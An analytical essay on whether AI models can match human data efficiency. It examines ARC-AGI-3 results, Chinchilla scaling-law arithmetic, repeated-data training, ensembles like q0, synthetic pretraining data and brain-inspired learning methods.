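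ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, comes closer to measuring data efficiency directly. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes. Each action produces one new observation, so the number of actions measures how much experience the player used.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They played games for 90 minutes, saw each game only once, and did not know that the study was related to AI. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100 percent means roughly that a model completed every level in no more actions than that median, though doing better on some levels can offset doing slightly worse on others.

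Frontier models scored below 1 percent in March. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2 percent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By November, several models were at or near 100 percent. The table combines ARC Prize's scores with results under ARC Prize's standard setup that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | Highest official score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
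| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Measured by actions, the marginal factor is about one half, so the model is about twice as data-efficient as a typical successful player. Once a frontier model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

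The human baseline is tougher than it sounds because each level's median excludes people who failed that level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two people beat each one. In the 25 games with public data, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The baseline is easier than it sounds in another way, because the foundation paid people $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions. With about nine games in a session, players had good reason to try things quickly instead of thinking for several minutes before each move. They might need fewer actions if the foundation paid them for saving actions too.

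The models' scores also depend on what information they keep between moves. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher scores for the two OpenAI models and Gemini come from a setup that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the model's score. Keeping the reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer, because people can remember their plans from one move to the next.

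Good software around a model can make up for much of this forgetting. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on a freely available Chinese model, that saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's contest without training any parameters on the test games. Smaller models without such software still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55 percent on it, compared with 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

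### Whether the games are really new to the models

A model that has practised on similar games has less to learn from a new one. The researcher Guanghan Ning looked for signs of such practice using Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The Decoder reports that Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Ning's result is a reason not to generalise too far from ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed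 rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

People bring relevant practice too. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the older grid puzzles as an image-processing task, which fits a common objection that the puzzles favour human vision. A person sees at once that some squares form a shape or a mirror image, while a language model often receives the grid as rows of numbers. This objection makes the low scores of earlier models weaker evidence of poor learning. It doesn't undermine the latest scores, because matching people is a greater achievement if the games favour them.

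None of these scores accounts for pretraining data. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, therefore excludes large language models when he uses the puzzles to study data efficiency. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he trained a small model from random parameters on about 1,000 puzzles, without the answers to the test questions. After an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, it solved 44 percent of the first version's public test puzzles and reached 7 percent on the second version. A model trained with ordinary gradient descent can evidently learn a lot from little data when the subject is narrow and the training puzzles cover all the necessary concepts.

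### Whether the million-fold gap measures the wrong thing

Some people accept that models learn a million times less efficiently than humans in training but think it hardly matters. The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* argues that the figure is "measuring the wrong loop". Training is the outer loop, which a developer pays for once, spreading the cost over billions of sessions. The inner loop is the learning within a session, when the model has to learn about a new problem from the prompt and its own attempts. If learning in the inner loop keeps improving, inefficient training costs the developer money but doesn't limit what the model can learn.

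The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence for this view. They also complicate the lab's argument that the brain proves efficient learning is possible, because a network trained by ordinary gradient descent can now learn some new things from as little experience as a person needs. The network acquired that ability from an enormous corpus, so the gap in total data remains, but a user with a new problem doesn't have to supply the corpus again.

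Patel sets out the same argument and gives two reasons for doubting it. First, training improves a model most where thousands of copies can attempt the same task under identical conditions, as they can with software. Nobody can replay a court case or an election a thousand times, and it is unclear whether skill gained on repeatable tasks carries over to such work. Second, a model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

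On-policy self-distillation, a method that Patel considers promising, would make those lessons last. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context acts as the student. The student attempts the task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This gives a signal at every token instead of one reward for the whole attempt, and it doesn't need a program to check the answer. It still requires the teacher to have learned the right things during the session. If the method works from a single user's data, much of the remaining marginal gap would come from models failing to retain what they can already learn in a session.

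## How far larger models and more computing can reduce the data needed

The lab's third premise is that scaling up current methods cannot by itself close the gap. Scaling does help, because a larger model needs less text to reach the same loss, and extra computing power lets a developer train on the same text many times. A standard formula estimates how much data larger models save, and experiments since 2025 show how much repeated training can help.

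### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions:

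L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every word of a text.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from having limited training data.

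The formula adds these terms, so a larger model lowers A/N^a, but no number of parameters can reduce B/D^b, the loss that comes from too little data.

The exponents a and b determine how fast each term shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph, fitted the formula again and got 0.3478 and 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla itself a loss of

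1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Most of that loss is unavoidable, and the rest comes about equally from the model's limited size and its limited data.

### What unlimited parameters would save

Patel uses the law in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that growth cannot explain human efficiency. He starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developer divided a fixed computing budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. He then asks how much less data an infinitely large model would need to reach the same loss, and answers that it would need about a tenth. He leaves out the derivation, but it is short:

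1. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D.
2. Under that limit, the loss is lowest when a 1 percent increase in N would help exactly as much as a 1 percent increase in D. This happens when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, or A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b.
3. The two avoidable terms then add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. If N becomes infinite, A/N^a disappears. The data term can grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value without raising the total loss, so the data needed falls by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

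With the unrounded original exponents, the saving is

(1 + 0.2849/0.3392)^(1/0.2849) = 8.5.

The corrected exponents give a 7.1-fold saving. Patel says that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and he is right for any exponents close to these, since A, B and E cancel out of the calculation. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text with a equal to b, which simplifies the saving to 2^(1/b). That saving would reach 1,000-fold only if b were about 0.1, roughly a third of the values in the original and corrected fits.

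However, the limit depends heavily on starting from a compute-optimal model, which by the corrected fit trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. Its size limits it more than its data does, so extra parameters would replace more of its training text than they would for a compute-optimal model.

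The table applies the corrected formula to three models. The last is a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters, as Patel assumes, and 100 trillion training tokens, which is within his range.

| Starting model | Training tokens | Tokens needed with 150 trillion parameters | Tokens needed with unlimited parameters | Greatest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 210 billion | 190 billion | 7 times |
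| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 530 billion | 460 billion | 33 times |
| Frontier model, 5 trillion parameters | 100 trillion | 20 trillion | 12 trillion | 8 times |

For a model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text, increasing model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 180. Some of the difference between a model's corpus and a person's reading therefore comes from companies' decision to build small models and train them on more text. Patel's figure of ten leaves this out. But even 460 billion tokens is 2,300 times what he estimates a person takes in, so size alone still does not explain the gap.

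### Whether a brain-sized model would be different

Defenders of current methods reply that the formula is unreliable for a network as large as the brain. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, at least 6,000 times as many as the parameters in the largest model used to derive the formula. A person's 200 million tokens are a twenty-fifth of the smallest training set used. Childhood is short, but a brain can form an enormous number of connections, so evolution may have produced a huge network that trains on very little. AI developers have had plenty of text and limited computing, so they have trained much smaller networks on far more text. The writer Gwern has proposed training huge artificial networks on little data, as the brain does.

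The reply is right that extrapolating is dangerous. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the difference in computing grew. If you apply the formula anyway to a model with 150 trillion parameters and 200 million training tokens, it predicts about the same loss as for an ordinary model with 54 million parameters and 1.4 billion training tokens. People guess the next token worse than small models do, so they don't contradict this prediction, but that mostly confirms that loss is a poor way to compare people with models.

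But the formula could fail in either direction outside its range, and the available evidence does not favour the brain-size argument. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs that did not fit the law. These runs had the fewest tokens for their size, less than 0.4 per parameter. Some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models that used a similar amount of computing, and nobody has explained why. A brain would have at most one token for every 500,000 synapses, far fewer for its size than even those runs.

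In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested large models on little data more carefully, training models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size because it overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training text that don't help with new text. The researchers then adjusted weight decay, a form of regularisation (the general name for measures against overfitting). Weight decay discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one.

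With the stronger weight decay, every increase in size lowered the loss, but towards a floor:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model was within 0.04 of that floor. It matched the best standard model with 2.09 times less data, and an infinitely large model would raise that saving only to 2.29 times. So under the best version of ordinary training that Kim and colleagues found, models get almost all the benefit of size while they are still much smaller than a brain.

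Their curve is based on four model sizes, and the brain has about 100,000 times as many synapses as their largest model had parameters. Models might learn differently at some size nobody has tried. A synapse may also do more than a parameter, which would make the brain effectively even larger. These possibilities are good reasons not to treat Patel's tenfold limit as fixed, but they are not evidence that a larger model trained in the usual way would learn as a person does.

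### Training repeatedly on the same text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while developers quadruple the computing they use for pretraining each year. The simplest way to use the extra computing is to train on the same text again. The original Chinchilla law can't predict the result because its D doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains.

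The benefit of repeating training text runs out quickly. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that the first four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, with useful gains up to about 16 passes and none beyond about 40. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how loss on unseen text starts to rise again when training goes on for too long, undoing earlier progress.

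Ensembles partly overcome this problem. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting parameters and a different ordering of the text, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected floor for a single model of any size, so the text contains more useful information than a single model learns from it. One explanation is that a text contains many useful patterns and each model happens to learn different ones.

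Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing because every member has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues reduced this computing by distillation, in which a new model trains on text generated by an existing model or ensemble. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained on a mixture of the original text and text from an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

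The same techniques also helped a model that was already pretrained. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. That figure probably overstates the benefit of ensembles, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Smaller training batches and repeated passes over the data raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent without an ensemble.

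### Slowrun and the newest records

Q Labs, a research company, turned this kind of training into an open challenge called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and nearly unlimited computing, and try to reach the lowest loss on text the model has not seen. In March, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency (*NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

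Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised this to 12.9 times in June. Their method, also called q0, produces many models from a few long training runs:

1. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Each cycle lasts two passes over the text. The high rate pushes the model away from its current solution, the low rate lets it settle on another, and the program saves a copy.
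2. After the first few cycles, each new copy trains on the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token, as well as on the text itself. These probabilities contain extra information, such as which wrong words were nearly right.
3. A small set of text that no copy has trained on determines how much weight each copy's predictions get in the final average.

| Result | Training text | Data saving |
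|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size, projected (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times |
| Slowrun ensemble, March 2026 (Q Labs) | 100 million tokens | 10 times |
| q0, June 2026 (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times |

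q0 also did better on tests. Its average score on three sets of questions about science and everyday physical knowledge matched what a standard model would score with 16 times as much text. But these models are still weak. The best version answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, so the result does not show that a frontier model could do as well with a tenth of its training text.

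Mandal and colleagues' 12.9-fold saving exceeds the sevenfold to ninefold limit from the Chinchilla law, even though their models had only 1.8 billion parameters. That limit evidently applies to one way of training, not to neural networks in general. Regularisation and ensembles are old techniques, and Q Labs reported its tenfold gain within a few weeks of starting the challenge, which suggests that developers had ignored some easy savings while text was plentiful.

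The savings require a lot of computing. The best version of q0 made 960 passes over its training text in total, so it processed 96 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on about 1.3 billion. Someone who counts every token a learner processes, as Byrnes would for AlphaZero's games against itself, could reasonably call q0 about 74 times less efficient than ordinary training. q0 is useful when text is scarce, but it does not show that a model can learn much from reading something once.

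Time may be another obstacle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that getting the best possible result from a fixed body of text can take an impractical number of training steps. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so adding chips speeds up training only up to a point. The experiments used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and at most 3 billion tokens, and nobody knows how the trade-off changes for models as large as those that companies sell.

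### Making extra training data

A developer can use computing to generate more data from a text instead of repeating it. Yang and colleagues did this in 2025 with Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. They searched a corpus for pairs of documents on related subjects and trained a model to write the second document from the first. The model then wrote new documents based on the whole corpus, and they added these to the training text. Unlike ordinary pretraining, which treats each document separately, this method also uses the fact that two documents can express the same idea in different ways.

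Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, a much larger scale than Slowrun. Compared with repeating the original text, it improved question answering by up to about 60 percent as much as training on 20 times as much real text did. Because the first few doublings of a corpus help more than later ones, the same improvement would take less than 12 times as much real text. But the documents came from a model trained on the same corpus, unlike the textbook passages in GPT-BERT's training data, which drew on what a larger model had learned from its own training text.

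Lee and colleagues trained a model on about 160 million tokens of data with no words in it before training it on language. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step, with every cell following the same rule and responding only to its neighbours. The researchers generated rules at random, kept the runs with complex patterns and converted the grids into tokens. To predict the next grid, the model had to work out the rule from the earlier ones, which could be good practice for finding patterns in text. After ordinary training, its perplexity, a measure of error calculated by raising e to the power of the loss, was up to 6 percent lower than that of a model that had not trained on the automata. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

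That result has not held up well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a 5.4 percent improvement with the original settings. Making the random starting values for the tokens 50 times smaller then improved both models, but it helped the model not trained on automata more, which closed the gap. With the same total computing, training partly on automata, nested brackets or other artificial sequences never led to a lower loss than training only on language. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeated passes over the text worked better than adding artificial sequences.

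Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when they added the artificial data to the usual training and didn't count the extra computing. The automata and brackets helped models that had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they started training on language. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

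### Why the savings do not multiply

It is tempting to multiply these figures. Unlimited parameters save 7.1 times, four passes save 4 times, Kim and colleagues' methods save 5.17 times and q0 saves 12.9 times. Together that would be

7.1 × 4 × 5.17 × 12.9 = 1,900,

which would close much of the gap. But the calculation counts the same savings several times. The 5.17 already includes unlimited model size, and q0's 12.9 already includes repeated passes, strong regularisation and averaging over many models.

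The baselines also differ. Kim and colleagues compared their models with a standard method that already repeated the text as often as was useful, while Q Labs compared its ensemble with an ordinary model trained on more data. Even methods that look unrelated may fix the same weakness. The 5.4 percent gain from cellular automata disappeared when Stern and colleagues chose better starting values, because those values gave the model whatever the automata had provided. The only way to find out how much data a combination of methods saves is to train a model with all of them.

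A data saving measured in a small experiment may also shrink in a large one. Kim and colleagues expect theirs to stay constant as the amount of text increases, but they tested only 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Qwen 3's training corpus is more than 20,000 times as large as the largest amount they tested.

The largest data saving measured with these methods, judged by pretraining loss, is therefore about one order of magnitude. After the allowances for the senses and prior knowledge, people are still roughly two to four orders of magnitude more data-efficient than models. If the gap is only two orders and the saving also holds for large models, existing methods could close about one of the two. No experiment so far suggests that they could close the whole gap.

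### What drove recent progress

Established companies may already be narrowing the gap if most of the recent progress in AI has come from better learning algorithms. If it has come from better data, models may have improved without learning much more from each token. Patel leans towards data, because he doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in the last few years and because open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model's answers also reflect whatever it gained from a better algorithm, so a competitor who trains on them benefits from that algorithm without learning what it was.

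In September 2026, researchers compared how much newer text and newer recipes for building and training models improve pretraining. They took one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Newer text reduced the computing needed to reach the same average score on ten tests by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These two effects were mostly independent. The tests were fairly easy, and most were multiple choice.

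Three months later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's own frontier models over time and their scores on an index of general capability. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If models keep improving without enormous training runs, much of their progress must come from something other than computing.

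The lab's upper estimate, a factor of a million, requires a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model trained on that much text with McCandlish's figure of 10^26 operations could use only about 83 billion parameters for each token. That is possible, since many models use just a fraction of their parameters at a time, but this limit makes such a large corpus less likely for most of those Claude models.

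Kaplan's claim and the September experiment conflict less than they seem to. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, ten million times less than 10^26. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered text because they have little capacity to spare for bad pages. Many advances in model design also matter mainly at large scale, where they keep training stable or make long inputs practical, so an experiment with small models misses most of their benefit. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the improvement since 2024.

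The word "algorithmic" can have different meanings too. The research group Epoch AI counts filtering training data as software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because it reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. In the September experiment, the same filtering counted as an improvement in data. If Kaplan uses "algorithmic" as broadly as Epoch AI uses "software", his account and the experiment's could both be right about the same change.

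Both claims concern the computing needed for a given capability, not the data. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Developers can achieve that while training on more text than before, by choosing better pages or getting more out of each operation. Measuring progress in data efficiency would require training models with each year's methods on the same fixed text, as Slowrun does, and comparing the results.

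## Learning methods taken from the brain

Repeated training and ensembles have so far cut the data a model needs by about a factor of ten. Flapping Airplanes hopes for a much larger reduction, and thinks it is possible because the brain already learns from far less data than models do.

### What the brain proves

The argument has three steps:

1. People learn abilities such as grammar from much less data than current models need.
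2. The brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could in principle do whatever it does.
3. Some program therefore exists that learns those abilities from as little data as a person does.

The conclusion is sound if the first step still holds after a fair count of what people see and inherit, but it establishes very little. A cell-by-cell simulation of a newborn's brain would satisfy it, though nobody knows how to write one. The right method might also be a combination of parts that researchers already have. Index Ventures states its version of the argument cautiously, writing that there "may be entirely new learning paradigms still waiting to be discovered".

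Theorists already had a proof, independent of the brain, that data-efficient learning is possible. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves its influence, and the method predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions using these weights. Commenters on the LessWrong essay point out that it needs a lot of data only when what it is learning is enormously complex. However, it also needs infinite computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that efficient learning can take little power.

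Continually changing connections while learning may be efficient only in a brain. A synapse stores the strength of a connection and uses it in the same place, and trillions of synapses work at once. A graphics chip has to fetch parameters from memory, so it is most efficient when many copies of a model share each fetch. If every copy kept changing its own parameters as it learned, as every brain does, the copies could share fewer fetches and much of the chip's capacity would go unused.

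The lab itself draws a comparison with flight. Birds had shown for thousands of years that something heavier than air can fly, but the first powered airplane flew only in 1903, and it had fixed wings and propellers.

### What the lab has said about its methods

The founders have described a direction but no specific method. The Decoder reports that they expect to need new loss functions, "weird, new ideas" and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. Cahn writes that the company will "make bets in a variety of directions", all inspired by the data efficiency of biology.

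Borrowing from biology without copying it requires knowing which parts matter. Byrnes points out, and the LessWrong essay repeats, that a physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, though in a computer the transistor only has to be on or off. Much of what happens inside a nerve cell may be just as irrelevant to learning. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* is more hopeful about NeuroAI, which applies neuroscience to AI and uses AI to model intelligent behaviour, and expects lessons from the brain to improve data efficiency, energy efficiency and flexibility. Gwern doubts this, observing in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even attention, the usual example of a borrowed idea, is only very loosely inspired by the brain, and that complete wiring maps of brains have contributed nothing to leading models.

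The lab has been most concrete about the software it has been writing for Nvidia's chips. Ben Spector did related work at Stanford, where he co-wrote *ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025), on software that spreads AI work over several chips. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), a post from the same group, Hazy Research, explains that a model normally runs as a long series of small programs called kernels, which leaves the chip's memory connection partly unused. The group merged the kernels for a small Llama model into one, which used 78 percent of the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100 chip and outperformed existing systems by a factor of more than 1.5.

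Skill in writing kernels could indirectly help the search for new learning methods. Engineers have tuned the standard software for standard models, so an unusual learning rule may run slowly on it regardless of its merits. Researchers who write their own kernels can test such a rule more fairly.

In January the founders said they would build in public and release research artifacts soon, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). As of early December, the lab appears to have published no paper, code or measurement on data efficiency, so all the evidence about which mechanisms might work comes from outside the lab. The lack of publications isn't evidence of failure, because ten months is a short time for research that Cahn expects to take five to ten years.

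### Learning rules other than backpropagation

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how much it contributed to the error. The standard way to calculate those contributions is backpropagation, which starts with the error at the output and works backwards. If a unit feeds the output through a connection of strength 0.5, and the output was 0.2 too high, then in the simplest case the unit's share of the error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The program then passes that number further back, multiplying it by the strength of each earlier connection.

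This calculation would be difficult to carry out in a brain. The backward signal has to use the same strength, 0.5, as the forward connection, but a synapse carries signals mainly in one direction, so a separate return path would need a matching strength. Backpropagation also separates the forward and backward phases cleanly and updates many layers together. Nobody has found an obvious equivalent of any of this in the brain, and the LessWrong essay concludes that the brain almost certainly uses some other rule.

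Researchers have proposed several rules that a brain could follow more easily:

- In predictive coding, each layer tries to predict the activity of a neighbouring layer, and connections change to reduce the local mismatch. The network has to settle over several rounds before each update.
- In equilibrium propagation, the network settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer. Each connection then changes according to the difference between the two states.
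- In target propagation, extra connections learn to run the network in reverse, which gives each layer a target for what its activity should have been.

None of these methods has matched backpropagation in training leading AI models. Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that every biologically plausible rule since 1949 has performed worse than backpropagation, or at best about as well. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation, who suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

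This is fairly strong evidence against copying the brain's learning rule, because that rule had to work with slow, noisy cells that can communicate only locally. Chips don't have those limits, so a rule designed around them has no obvious advantage on a chip. However, developers judge learning rules mostly on ordinary workloads, where text is plentiful. A rule that does worse with a trillion tokens could still do better with 100 million, and BabyLM or Slowrun would be an inexpensive way to test this.

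Improving gradient descent may be easier than replacing it. Adam, a version that adapts the step size for each parameter, has remained in wide use for over a decade despite many proposed successors. Muon, introduced in 2024, improves on Adam. It spreads each update more evenly over the directions in which a layer's parameters can move. According to the essay, more gains of this kind are likely, but they probably won't add up to several orders of magnitude.

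### Innate drives and loss functions

The lab's interest in new loss functions parallels a suggestion the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, that people learn efficiently because the genome encodes good reward functions. Hunger, pain, curiosity, surprise and other people's reactions guide a child toward what is worth learning. Pretraining, by contrast, gives every token the same kind of signal, whether it comes from a mathematical proof or a website's cookie notice.

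In the head-camera experiments, a model learned nouns better when it trained only on utterances about visible things. An inborn tendency to look where a speaker is looking could lead a child to many of those utterances without instruction, so the experiments give some idea of how much such a drive could help.

Curiosity has the best experimental support. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so a program that learns only from the score has almost nothing to learn from. A curiosity bonus rewards the program for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one simple version, the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. According to the LessWrong essay, DeepMind's Agent57, which was rewarded for novelty both within a single playthrough and over its whole training, beat the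 standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection.

Agent57's result measures how well a program eventually plays, not how little practice it needs. The program in Dubey and colleagues' experiment also had a curiosity reward, but still needed about 4 million inputs for a game that people finished in 3,000. Curiosity can make an otherwise impossible game learnable and still leave the learner far less efficient than a person. Background knowledge can also substitute for curiosity. Language models have finished *Pokémon Red*, another game in which useful exploration is hard, because their training had already given them information about towns, doors and battles.

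People may also learn efficiently because they choose their own data. In theory, finding a cut-off point to within a thousandth of its range takes roughly 1,000 examples picked at random, but only about 10 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the remaining range. One commenter on the essay expects similar gains as AI training shifts from copying other people's text to learning from a model's own attempts, which reveal its particular mistakes.

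Gwern doubts that children choose nearly so well. They will watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a child he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the sound. He asks how a brain that wastes so much time could be even more efficient the rest of the time. Repetition might teach a child more than an adult can see, but it doesn't look much like an optimal search for information.

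The larger difficulty is finding the right drives without the hundreds of millions of years of trials that evolution had. Developers would have to design the drives by hand or use computing power to search for them. A simple drive like curiosity may be easy to rediscover, but social drives are probably much harder. Byrnes has written at length about reward functions because they matter for safety, but even he thinks they explain little of the gap in efficiency.

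### World models and replay

A learner can need less real experience if it also practises in a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the result of each action. Brains seem to do something similar. During rest and sleep, cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences, a process neuroscientists call replay.

DreamerV3, published by Hafner and colleagues in 2023, works in four stages:

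1. The program acts in a real environment, such as a game, and stores what happens.
2. A world model trains on the stored experience until it can predict future observations and rewards.
3. A second part of the program, the actor, tries out sequences of actions inside the world model. A third part, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation will eventually lead to.
4. Training makes the actor's more promising actions more likely, and the improved actor goes back to the real environment.

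DreamerV3 equalled or beat specialised programs across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. According to the LessWrong essay, it was also the first program to collect diamonds in the building game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations or a planned series of lessons. Collecting diamonds takes thousands of decisions, with very few rewards along the way.

Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), found diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of paid players, then practised only inside the simulation. It did substantially better than earlier programs that had copied human play from 100 times as much data. In another test, only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements, yet the program predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with complete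 records. This is promising for robotics because ordinary video is plentiful but records of a robot's exact movements are scarce. Still, 2,500 hours of play would fill about five months of a person's waking life.

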